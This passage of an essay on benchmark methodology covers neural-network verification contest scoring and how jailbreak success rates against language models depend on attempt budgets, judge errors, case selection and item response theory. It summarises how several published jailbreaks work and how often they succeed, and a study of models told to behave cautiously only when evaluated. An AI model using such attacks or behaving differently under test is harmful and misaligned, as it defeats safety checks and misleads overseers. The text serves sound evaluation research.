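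The organisers rescale so that all benchmarks count equally, which is reasonable when one has 12 cases and another has 1,080. Dividing by the number of cases would also correct for size, and it would keep the gaps visible. Under that method, α,β-CROWN would have scored about 1,536. But very hard benchmarks would then hardly affect the ranking. If the best tool solved 2% of a benchmark's cases, no tool could gain more than two points from it, and developers would have less reason to work on the hardest problems. Rescaling is defensible for choosing a winner, but anyone judging the state of verification from the results needs the unscaled percentages, which Kaulen and colleagues print next to the scores.

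A ranking by total score can also miss a tool's particular strengths. König and colleagues analyzed the 2022 competition's category for convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition. β-CROWN solved 312 cases and Marabou solved 122, but Marabou solved 36 cases that no other tool did, compared with 15 for β-CROWN.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on the image and looking at the output, but in 2025 the organisers found that some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another. Different hardware can round numbers differently, which is enough to change the result when an image lies very close to the boundary between two labels.

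This also affected tools that hadn't found the counterexamples. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports that a property holds and another reports that it fails, the second must produce a valid counterexample, and if it does, the first loses 150 points. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results, one requiring an exact violation on the organisers' machine and the other allowing a tolerance of one millionth.

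| Tool | Exact check | Small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 |

The official rankings are based on the exact check. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told participants that the choice of check only swapped fifth and sixth place. That is true of the ranking by total score, but scores on some benchmarks changed completely.

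Under the exact check, NNV won the CIFAR-100 benchmark with 190 proofs, while α,β-CROWN scored 67.9 with 100 proofs and 29 counterexamples. The benchmark has only 200 cases, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs must contradict α,β-CROWN's counterexamples, yet both tools earned points on those cases. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong, so its points fell from 1,900 to −1,140 and its score from 100 to 0. Because scores are rescaled to the top tool, α,β-CROWN's score rose to 100 and PyRAT's rose from 45.3 to 66.7, although neither tool's answers had changed. A tool's score therefore depends on the other entrants, as it did with the purse.

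SoundnessBench gives a better idea of which check was right. Each of its 50 cases has a deliberately hidden counterexample, so no correct proof should exist. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18. The exact check gave them points for these, and they scored 84 and 36 on the benchmark. With the tolerance, both scored zero. The exact check was lenient towards false proofs, even though it sounds stricter. False proofs are probably the most dangerous mistake a verifier can make.

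### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) kept the points and the rescaling but changed how counterexamples are checked. A counterexample image must now satisfy the input conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software versions. The counterexample earns full points if the output violates the property, either exactly or only within a tolerance of one ten-thousandth. If the violation is exact, any tool that claimed a proof counts as wrong. If it is only within the tolerance, that tool keeps its points.

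Two tools can therefore still earn points for opposite answers on a borderline case. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, and it avoids penalizing tools for rounding errors. But it also means an assessor can't count the settled cases by adding up the credited proofs and counterexamples.

Of the 13 tools, α,β-CROWN came first again, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV and CORA. Vibecheck was a new tool, which its developers made in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It mostly combines techniques that other verifiers already used, along with a search procedure that its developers describe as "maybe new". It may therefore be like the imaginary MiniSAT′++, which could win a medal without solving anything that its predecessors couldn't. Its second place doesn't show whether this is so. Its marginal contribution would help to answer that, and the organisers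 have published the results needed to calculate it.

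## Whether scores can be compared

In the 2025 verification contest, most tools got two different scores for the same runs, depending on how the organisers checked counterexamples. Test results for language models can vary much more in this way. A ranking of attacks, or of the models they attack, can change with the number of attempts allowed, the choice of judge and chance, even if the attacks and models stay the same.

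### Counting attempts

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p each time someone tries it on a request, independently of earlier tries. All K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

- chance of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 10 tries, 63% in 100 and 98% in 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison that gave one attack 392 tries and the other only one. In it, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta, while an older attack called GCG succeeded on 31%. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Huang's team collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked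 the most harmful-looking of the 392 for the judge to assess. GCG spends 500 steps adjusting a string of characters attached to the request, but the comparison used only one response, generated at the end. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries too, using the strings from its intermediate steps.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the settings mattered. They collected 49 responses to each request under every setting, from two sizes of Llama 2. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily as the settings became more random.

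This can happen because the average success rate on one try doesn't determine the rate over many tries. If an attack always works on 20% of requests and never on the rest, its success rate is 20% after one try and after 49. If it has a 20% chance per try on every request, the rate rises from 20% after one try to almost 100% after 49. Settings with more randomness raised the chance of success on many requests from almost zero to a small value, which is enough when there are many tries.

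For the same reason, putting an average rate into the formula usually gives an answer that is too high. Gray Swan's first automated attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts on Claude Fable 5.1 in the coding test. If its chance of success had been the same in all 40 scenarios, 200 attempts on each would almost certainly have broken all of them, but it broke 31.

Simply repeating a request can work about as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each with highly random sampling, and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaks had reported 88% for the best one on this model, with about 50 tries, and less than 60% for most of the others. The studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. But the earlier study's baseline tried each request only once.

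Readers often can't tell which kind of rate a paper reports. That study uses "Top-1" for a union (the share of requests on which at least one try works), while the paper on the GPTFuzzer jailbreak uses it for a best single score (the success rate of the best prompt template).

### Eleven attacks on the same budget

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 11 published attacks and allowed each the same number of calls to the target model. Every response counted as a call, including refusals and responses an attack used for practice. The paper uses target calls as the limit because every attack needs them, anyone can count them, and companies limit them by restricting or suspending accounts.

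These are the success rates of five of the attacks on 100 harmful requests, averaged over five target models:

| Calls allowed | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% | 24.4% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% | 77.2% |

ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and embeds it in another task, is the best attack at every call budget, but the order of the others changes with the budget. TAP, which uses a second language model to develop and prune a tree of prompts, is well ahead of Best-of-N, which only changes characters at random, at five calls. They tie at 30, and Best-of-N leads at 100. Among the eight attacks that can keep producing new prompts, PAIR is last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100.

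The other three attacks use a short fixed list of prompts. One, CodeAttack, has eight templates and succeeded on 91.2% of the requests, so with at most eight calls it did better than every 100-call attack except ReNeLLM.

However, attacks that make the same number of target calls can differ in how much other work they require. To succeed on 60% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed only one target call per request, but it also made about 17 calls to the model that writes its prompts. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls and about seven calls to its own prompt-writing model. An attacker who fears a ban would choose ReNeLLM, while one whose main expense is running the prompt-writing model might prefer PAIR. Counting target calls also leaves out the human work of writing templates, which is most of the effort in CodeAttack.

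Scores also depend on which model writes the prompts. When He and colleagues replaced that model with another of similar size, Rainbow Teaming's success rate at 100 calls fell from 77.2% to 66.4%, which moved it from third place to fifth. They recommend publishing the whole curve of success against budget. If two curves cross, the better attack depends on how many calls a real attacker would have.

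### Two equally accurate judgements

Equal budgets don't help if the judge treats the results unequally. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally easy to break:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share of harmful responses the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Share of safe responses the judge wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
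| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

The reported rate combines correct catches with false alarms:

- reported rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

For system A, this is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For B, it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. B looks 14 points worse, although the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. More test cases would only make the false difference look more certain.

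If the catch and false-alarm rates were the same for both systems, the reported difference would be

- (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × true difference

A mediocre judge with the same error rates on every system makes the differences between systems look smaller, but it keeps them in the right order as long as it flags harmful responses more often than safe ones. A judge whose error rates vary between systems is worse for ranking because it can change their order.

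Judges probably make more errors on some models and attacks than on others. Attacks that append gibberish to a request may confuse the target into rambling, which some judges count as success. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same report, a jailbreak's success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order of the two models.

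Changing the judge can also make little difference. When He and colleagues scored CodeAttack with one judge in their main comparison and another in a later experiment, its score fell from 89% to 86% on the smaller of two OpenAI open-weight models and from 82% to 76% on the larger.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found that their model judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe. They sent eight open-weight models 264 requests, first as written and then disguised by jailbreaks. The average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the five larger models seemed safer under attack. The possible explanations they list include judge error and models refusing because they recognise the jailbreak. If judge error was the cause, the judges' error rates must have differed between the two sets of responses, because equal rates would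 have shrunk the difference without reversing it.

### False alarms add up in a union

A union counts a request as broken if the judge flags any response to it, so every extra try is another chance of a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags a safe response with probability f, independently each time, then

- chance of at least one false alarm in K tries = 1 − (1 − f)^K

The formula for repeated attacks also applies here, with the judge's mistakes in place of successful attacks. With a false-alarm rate of 2% and 36 tries per request, the chance of at least one false alarm is 52%. An assessor testing a perfectly safe model on 100 requests would therefore report that about 52 of them got through. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a judge that wrongly flags no more than about one safe response in 700.

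Taking a union mostly makes missed successes less common. If five attacks succeed on a request, a judge that misses 30% of harmful responses will miss all five only 0.2% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. A union therefore reduces missed successes but increases false positives, so a judge that seems cautious enough for scoring single attacks may flag responses far too readily for scoring a union.

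The 36 tries are the bijection variants that Maple and colleagues ran on each request, with one automated classifier as the judge. On Llama 3.1 8B, the variants together broke 43% of requests, but only 2.69% of all responses counted as successes. Even if no attack had worked, a classifier that independently mistook about 1.6% of failed responses for successes would have produced the same 43%. False alarms can't be the whole explanation, because the best variant reached 17%, far more than evenly spread false alarms would give it. Still, some of the 43% could be classifier error, and the classifier's verdicts alone can't show how much.

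The 52% depends on the judge's mistakes being independent, which they probably aren't. A model often refuses the same request in similar words, and a judge that misreads one refusal will probably misread the next. If the judge always made the same mistake on the same request, the union's false-alarm rate would stay at 2% however many tries there were. Suppose instead that the judge wrongly flags 20% of the safe responses to a tenth of the requests and makes no mistakes on the rest. Its overall false-alarm rate is still 2%, but over 36 tries the union wrongly counts about 10% of safe requests. If its mistakes never fell on the same request twice, which is unlikely, the union would wrongly count 72% of them.

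An attack that uses a judge to choose among its own responses adds to the problem, because it favors responses that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Choosing with a separate scoring model should reduce this effect. Chouldechova and colleagues found that doing so lowered the success rate only modestly. That is mildly reassuring, but Huang's team had trained the scorer in the same way as the judge, so the two may make the same mistakes.

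The simplest remedy is for a person to read the responses the judge flagged. Only about 97 of the 3,600 responses from Llama 3.1 8B counted as successes, and one person could read those in a day. This wouldn't find successes the judge missed, but those matter less in a union.

Assessors can also run each successful attack again and count it only if it succeeds twice. If the false-alarm rate is 2% and mistakes are independent, the share of safe requests wrongly counted over 36 variants falls from 52% to 1.4%. But a real attack that works one time in ten would usually fail the second run, so the assessor would discard real vulnerabilities. Having a different judge score the same response avoids this problem, provided the two judges don't make the same mistakes.

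A third option is to estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct for it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a formula that goes back to Rogan and Gladen in 1978. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses the judge catches, and specificity is the share of safe responses it correctly passes:

- corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

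This removes the false difference between the systems, giving (0.46 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.76 + 0.84 − 1) = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.5 for system B.

In practice, assessors have to estimate both error rates from responses that people have labelled. With 50 labelled safe responses, an estimate of A's specificity would typically be off by about five points. If the estimate were 79% instead of 84%, A's corrected rate would be 45%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small sets of labels make the corrected rates and their confidence intervals unstable, and that correction methods can't fully make up for a poor judge. The correction can give a negative rate, for instance when the judge flags 1% of responses and its estimated false-alarm rate is 2%.

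Assessors also need separate labels for each system and type of attack, because the judge's errors distort rankings when their rates differ between systems or attacks. Correcting a union's score is harder, because its error rates depend on how the judge's mistakes overlap across tries. For a union, I expect reading the flagged responses to take less work and be more reliable.

### Winning by chance

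Even with equal budgets and a perfect judge, a ranking may depend on which test cases the organisers chose. In *Competitions in AI*, Fawcett, Vallati and colleagues (2023, written in 2016) measured this for solver competitions, first by removing one test case at a time. The main track of the 2016 SAT Competition had 500 formulas. Removing any one of 164 of them changed the ranking, and removing any one of 36 changed the order of the top three.

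Their main method is the bootstrap, which simulates many sets of cases from one. They drew 500 formulas at random, with replacement, from the original 500, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. They recalculated every solver's score on this new set from the existing results, and repeated the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of a solver's recalculated scores is its confidence interval.

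To rank the solvers, they started with the one that came first most often. Another solver tied with it if it did at least as well in roughly 5% or more of the resamples, with a stricter threshold to allow for the many comparisons. They then set aside the winning group and repeated the procedure on the rest.

| Competition track | Cases | Entrants | Tied for first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT 2016, main | 500 formulas | 29 | 17 |
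| SAT 2016, agile | 5,000 formulas | 26 | 1 |
| Planning 2014, satisficing | 280 problems | 20 | 2 |
| Planning 2014, optimal | 280 problems | 17 | 1 |
| ImageNet 2015, classification | 1,000 image categories | 62 | 3 |

The official winner of the main SAT track came first in only 38% of the resamples, and 16 different solvers came first at least once. The agile track had ten times as many cases, which helps to explain the contrast. But the optimal planning track, where programs had to find the best possible plan, had a clear winner and runner-up with only 280 problems. A few hundred cases can be enough to identify the best entrant if it is much better than the others.

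Fawcett and colleagues also found reversals, in which a lower-ranked entrant was placed in a higher group. In a 2015 contest to detect objects in video, the entry that officially came fourth was placed in the third group, behind three entries that tied for sixth. That contest had only 30 image categories. The reversals seem less important to me than the ties. An entrant with erratic results is harder to distinguish from the winner than a steady one, so it can join the winner's group despite a lower score.

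A tie means only that the cases don't separate two entrants. Fawcett and colleagues say they don't want to award 17 gold medals, and they think the official winner may well have deserved its place. They object to treating its lead as a fact about formulas outside the competition.

Many safety tests have far fewer cases. Gray Swan's attacker broke 31 of 40 coding scenarios on Claude Fable 5.1 and 27 of the same 40 on Claude Opus 5. Resampling the scenarios gives a 95% interval of 26 to 36 for Fable 5.1, which includes Opus 5's score. But the comparison also depends on which scenarios the attacker broke on each model. If the 27 were all among the 31, Opus 5 would do at least as badly as Fable 5.1 in only 1.5% of resamples, which would be fairly convincing evidence of a difference. If the two sets overlapped as little as possible, the figure would be about 23%. The published counts fit either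 case, so a reader would need the results for each scenario to know whether one model was safer against this attacker.

Resampling cases doesn't capture every source of uncertainty. He and colleagues resampled their harmful requests 2,000 times and found that the broad shapes of the curves held up, although some intervals overlapped at particular budgets. They note that these intervals don't account for variation from rerunning the attacks or for disagreement between judges.

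### The best of many noisy scores

Chance makes a ranking less reliable and also raises the top score, because the tool that comes first was usually lucky. Suppose ten attacks each have a true success rate of 50%, and an assessor runs each once on 100 requests, with independent results. The measured rates will typically be off by about five points in either direction, and the highest of the ten will be about 58% on average, although no attack's true rate is above 50%.

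The virtual best solver is an imaginary program that always picks the right solver for each formula. Competitions usually calculate its time by running each solver once and taking the fastest result. But many solvers make random choices as they search, so their times vary from run to run, and taking the fastest result makes the virtual best solver look faster than it is. Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016) demonstrate this in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* with a portfolio of identical copies of one solver. If one copy's time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 700 seconds, the fastest of 20 copies has a mean of 35 seconds. The virtual best solver looks 20 times as fast as a single copy, even though every copy has the same mean time.

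To measure the bias with real solvers, Cameron and colleagues ran 21 randomised solvers 50 times each on 50 random formulas. They compared the usual oracle, which takes the best of one run per solver, with a corrected oracle, which picks the solver with the best average for each formula and then takes a typical run. The usual oracle appeared to solve about 10% more formulas than the corrected one. Its penalised running time (lower is better) was 5,961 seconds, compared with 8,367 for the corrected oracle and 21,350 for the best single solver. About 16% of the usual oracle's apparent advantage over the best single solver was therefore luck.

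The bias grew with the number of randomised solvers and shrank with the number of runs averaged. It is probably small for application formulas, where randomised solvers made up only 4% of the oracle's choices, compared with 81% for random formulas. Language-model attacks are usually more like the random formulas, because the attack, the target or both may behave differently each time.

Whether this counts as bias depends on the attacker. The union of single runs is a fair estimate for an attacker who can run every attack on a request, because they benefit from a lucky run. It is too high for an attacker who must pick one attack beforehand, even if they know which attack is best on average for each request.

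In either case, an assessor who presents the best single score as the success rate of a particular attack needs to correct it. One way is to choose the attack using half of the requests and report its success rate on the other half. A new run on the same requests would remove the luck of the first run, but not the advantage of an attack that happens to suit those requests. Jailbreak researchers sometimes choose or tune a prompt template on the same requests they use to score it, and Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the resulting rate from the template's success rate on new requests.

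## How hard each test case is

A score also depends on how many of the test cases are easy. In the small grid, attack A breaks six requests and B breaks three. If the assessor had used the same attacks and system but left out requests 1 to 4, B would have led three to two, and the union would have been 4 of 6 (67%) instead of 8 of 10 (80%). To explain a score or compare it with somebody else's, an assessor needs a way to describe how hard the cases are.

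### Counting the tools that fail

Researchers in automated theorem proving have rated the hardness of their test problems since 1997. The problems come from TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), a library that Geoff Sutcliffe and Christian Suttner started because developers were testing programs on small sets of problems and abandoning some good ideas after unsuitable tests.

The rating is the share of leading systems that fail on a problem. The maintainers first sort the problems into classes with similar logical features, and set aside any problem that someone designed to suit or defeat a particular system. Within each class, they ignore a system if another one solves everything it solves and more. Then

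- hardness rating = remaining systems that fail on the problem / all remaining systems

A rating of 0 means that all of these systems solve the problem, and 1 means that none of them does. The same calculation works for the grid:

| Requests | Attacks that succeed | Rating, all four attacks | Rating without A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A, A2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 and 6 | A, A2, B | 0.25 | 0.33 |
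| 7 | B | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 8 | C | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 9 and 10 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With A2 in the portfolio, requests 1 to 4 look easier than 7 and 8. Without it, all six are equally hard, because one attack in three breaks each of them. A copied tool therefore makes the cases its original can solve look easier and the other solved cases look harder.

The rule about ignoring weaker systems gives some protection against copies. If A2 were a slightly worse copy of A that failed on request 1, A would break everything A2 broke and more, so A2 would drop out of the calculation. But an exact copy stays in, and so does a near-copy with even one success that A lacks. The MiniSat variants from 2009 suggest that such near-copies are common.

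A new tool can also raise a rating. Before attack C existed, requests 1 to 4 had a rating of 0.33 because only B failed on them. C fails on them too, which raises their rating to 0.50, though they are no harder to break than before. Researchers who use TPTP ratings to measure progress therefore sometimes use a version that can only fall.

Even a rating of 1 depends on which systems are in the pool. In 1996, a specialised program called EQP solved the Robbins problem, an algebra question that eminent mathematicians had failed to solve. TPTP still gave the problem a rating of 1 in 2024, because no general-purpose prover had solved it. Similarly, when every automated attack in a portfolio fails to make a model comply with a request, a skilled person may still succeed.

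### Neither trivial nor hopeless

Competition organisers mostly want cases that separate the entrants. *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* (Sutcliffe, 2026) describes using problems rated from 0.21 to 0.99 for the July 2026 edition of CASC, the theorem-proving contest. Most systems would solve problems rated below that range, and probably none would solve those rated 1. Including either group would not change the ranking but would use up time, and the whole contest has to run in about six hours.

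An upper limit on difficulty could be unfair to an unusual system whose best results are on problems that no other system can solve. CASC partly avoids this by letting entrants submit their systems early. If an early submission solves a problem for the first time, the problem's rating drops below 1 and it becomes eligible.

The SAT Competition has used one old solver, Minisat, to measure how hard formulas are, so the organisers don't need to run the entrants beforehand. In 2020, Froleyks and colleagues received 1,260 new formulas and removed the 248 that Minisat could solve in under ten minutes, a limit they call "somewhat arbitrary". They then took at most 14 formulas from each contributor, aiming for equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable ones. Without this quota, one person who sent 393 formulas could have dominated the set. The final 400 included 100 formulas from earlier competitions.

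The winner solved 264 of the 400, or 66%. If the organisers had added back the 248 easy formulas and the winner had solved them all, its score would have been 79%. The filter can also hide a weakness, because it removes the formulas that Minisat finds easy, and a solver that works very differently from Minisat might fail on those.

The SAT Competition now asks each main-track team for 20 new formulas, according to its *Benchmarks* page. At least ten must take MiniSat more than a minute and the team's own solver no more than an hour. The one-hour limit excludes formulas that are hopelessly hard, but it also lets teams submit ones that suit their own solver, so a quota for each contributor still seems useful.

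An early version of SMT-COMP's benchmark selection rules excluded formulas that all of the previous year's solvers had solved within five seconds, and any formula whose correct answer was unknown. The organisers of the 2020 SAT Competition kept 130 formulas with unknown answers because they could check the solvers' answers and proofs. A safety assessor usually doesn't know in advance whether a system can be made to answer a request, so excluding cases with unknown answers would leave almost nothing to test.

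*Robust Benchmark Set Selection for Boolean Constraint Solvers* (2013) says researchers accept competition sets partly because the sets change over time and usually reflect what the best current solvers can and can't do. These changes also make scores from different years hard to compare. The SAT competition winner solved 264 formulas in 2020 and 276 in 2026, but those two numbers don't show how much solvers improved over the six years.

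Selecting test cases by difficulty changes what the result of a safety assessment means. Suppose attacks succeed on 20 of 1,000 requests, and an assessor then makes a shorter list of 100 that includes all 20. The success rate rises from 2% to 20%. The shorter list is better for comparing attacks, but its success rate no longer estimates the rate for the original requests.

### Estimating hardness and ability together

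The TPTP rating treats all the remaining systems alike, although a failure by a strong tool is better evidence that a case is hard than a failure by a weak one. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers from the same results. Its two-parameter formula is

- probability that test-taker m passes case j = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ × (θₘ − bⱼ)))

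Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the difficulty of the case. When they are equal, the chance of passing is 50%. The discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance changes as ability moves above or below b. Three invented cases show the effect:

| Case | Ability −1 | Ability 0 | Ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0, a = 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| b = 0, a = 3 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| b = 2, a = 1 | 5% | 12% | 27% |

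The first two cases are equally difficult, but the second is much better at separating weak test-takers from strong ones. A program fits the model by searching for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed results table most probable.

Passing a difficult case earns no more credit than passing an easy one with the same discrimination (a). Once the program has estimated the cases' parameters, the ability of a test-taker who attempted all of them depends only on the sum of the a values of the cases they passed. In the simpler Rasch model, every case has the same discrimination, so two test-takers with the same number of passes get the same ability, even if one of them passed much harder cases. That test-taker must also have failed more of the easy cases, and those unexpected failures offset the unexpected passes.

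The test-takers can be tools or the systems under test. *HoF-Bench* (2026) treats software scanners as the test-takers and real security vulnerabilities as the cases, and runs each scanner configuration four times on each vulnerability. It uses a Rasch model because four runs are too few to estimate several separate skills. A version that allowed for extra variation between scanners and vulnerabilities fitted much better, which suggests that one strength per scanner and one difficulty per vulnerability leave out a good deal, perhaps because scanners have specialities. *Comprehensive Algorithm Portfolio Evaluation using Item Response Theory* (2023) adapts the theory to portfolios more generally, to describe each algorithm's strengths and weaknesses.

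### Applying it to safety benchmarks

Most of the recent work treats language models as the test-takers and counts a safe response as a pass. A case is then difficult if even fairly safe models tend to respond unsafely, which makes it easy for the attacker.

In the largest study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks and estimated a separate ability for each benchmark. A single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. They call the three abilities "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm", but say they can't clearly tell from the data whether there are two or three.

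The clearest conflict was between benchmarks of harmful requests and OR-Bench-Hard, where a model passes by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard. A model that refused everything would pass every test case with a harmful request and fail every one with a harmless request. A single scale of hardness would therefore mean little, which is a good argument for rating the two kinds of case separately, as TPTP does.

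The estimates can also be unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating cases using one half, and checked them on the other. On AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, those cases kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 68%. A portfolio of four or five attacks gives far less data on each case than a collection of 192 models, so an assessor who wants to rate cases by how the attacks did is probably better off using the simple share of failures.

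In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) mainly wanted to make testing more efficient. They used Fluid Benchmarking, which Hofmann and colleagues introduced in 2025 for tests of general capability. After each response, the method updates its estimate of the model's ability and chooses the case that should be most informative next, typically one with high discrimination that the model has about an even chance of passing.

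On AIR-Bench 2024, six cases per model were enough to rank ten new models in nearly the same order as the full set of 5,694, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random cases. Random selection did as well on HarmBench, and it did better on SafetyBench, with more than 3,000 cases, where its correlation was 0.97 compared with 0.82.

Six cases may be enough to rank models, but they are a poor test of whether a given model is safe. AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk, and six cases would leave nearly all of them untested. A model could do well on those six and still give dangerous help in an untested category.

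Spagliardi and colleagues also report that ability estimates separate models whose ordinary scores are close to the maximum. On a set of 1,000 adversarial conversations from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, and models with scores such as 95.7% and 99.9% could differ by nearly five units of ability. Much of this difference probably comes from measuring ability on a log-odds scale. Those two scores correspond to 43 unsafe responses and 1, and the log-odds of a safe response differ by 3.8 even without estimating case difficulty. The ability estimates ranked the models almost exactly as the ordinary scores did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark.

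A more distinctive use is to look for suspicious patterns, such as a model failing easy cases while passing hard ones, which may mean it is behaving differently on part of the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and to be as cautious as possible, either on every request or only on certain ones. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, their check flagged at least 90% of the selective runs but only 35% of the uniform ones, because a model that is more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary, safer model. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier ability raised detection to between 94% and 97%. These models were following a prompt, and a model that had learned to hide its behaviour could be harder to catch.

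Spagliardi and colleagues warn that a case's difficulty depends on which models were tested. The TPTP rating has the same limitation, and a more elaborate formula doesn't remove it.

### Leaving out the cases nobody solves

Before they trained and tested SATzilla, Xu and colleagues removed every formula that none of their candidate solvers could solve. They published results with both denominators, and the difference is large. These are the scores of the best single candidate on each type of formula:

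| Type of formula | Solver | Share of all formulas | Share of solvable formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Glucose2 | 71.7% | 85.0% |
| Crafted | Clasp2 | 49.7% | 67.4% |
| Random | Sparrow | 60.3% | 73.6% |

Leaving out unsolvable formulas also affects contribution scores. Sol's marginal contribution on crafted formulas was 8.1 percentage points, counting only the solvable ones. Counting all crafted formulas, it would be about 6 points.

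The exclusion was reasonable for training, because a formula that no candidate can solve doesn't help the selector learn which one to choose. Excluding unsolved cases is also harmless when someone only wants to rank tools on one set of cases, because dividing every count by 8 instead of 10 doesn't change the order. An assessor can fairly remove a faulty case, such as a model that never acquired the planted behaviour, if there is evidence of the fault besides the tools' failures.

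Excluding unsolved cases also invalidates a measurement of the system, because any portfolio with at least one success would have a union of 100%. In the grid, the union rises from 8 of 10 to 8 of 8. If the developer adds the defence that stops A and A2, the union should fall from 80% to 40%, but without the unsolved cases it stays at 100%, or 4 of 4. Attack B's success rate doubles from 3 of 8 to 3 of 4, even though it breaks the same three requests as before.

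It also makes each tool's score depend on the other tools. If A is the only attack, it breaks 6 of 6 solvable requests. A's score falls to 6 of 7 when B is added, and to 6 of 8 when C is added too. A's plain success rate, 6 of 10 requests, would stay the same throughout.

Item response theory leads almost automatically to excluding cases on which every test-taker gets the same result, because the best-fitting difficulty is infinite if all of them fail and minus infinity if all of them pass. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore removed such cases. Together with unanswered cases, these made up 188 of the 5,255. A request that every model refuses, or that every model answers, doesn't help to compare the models, but one that they all answer may be the most important on the list when deciding whether to release a model. Readers also can't judge whether an attack's failure on a request shows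 that the system is safe there if the request has been left out of the results.

### Giving harder cases more weight

Purse scoring already gave more credit for hard cases, since fewer solvers shared the points. CASC publishes a more direct measure, the state-of-the-art contribution. For each problem that a system solves, Sutcliffe takes the share of systems that fail on it, and then averages these shares over all the problems the system solves, leaving out those that every system solves. The grid shows how much depends on taking an average:

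| Attack | Requests broken | Sum of their ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2.50 | 0.42 |
| A2 | 6 | 2.50 | 0.42 |
| B | 3 | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| C | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

C comes first by the average, with the other three tied, but last by the sum, where A and A2 come first. A tool's average can also rise when it fails more often. If B stopped working on requests 5 and 6, its average would rise to 0.75, because only its success on request 7 would be left. CASC awards its trophies for the number of problems solved and reports this average separately, which seems right.

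Whichever version an assessor uses, a case that is hard for the tools may be unimportant in practice. Suppose request 7 asks for a rude limerick and request 5 asks for instructions for making a nerve agent. B breaks both, but it gets three times as much credit for the limerick because fewer attacks break that request. A developer should worry far more about request 5, especially because three of the four attacks break it.

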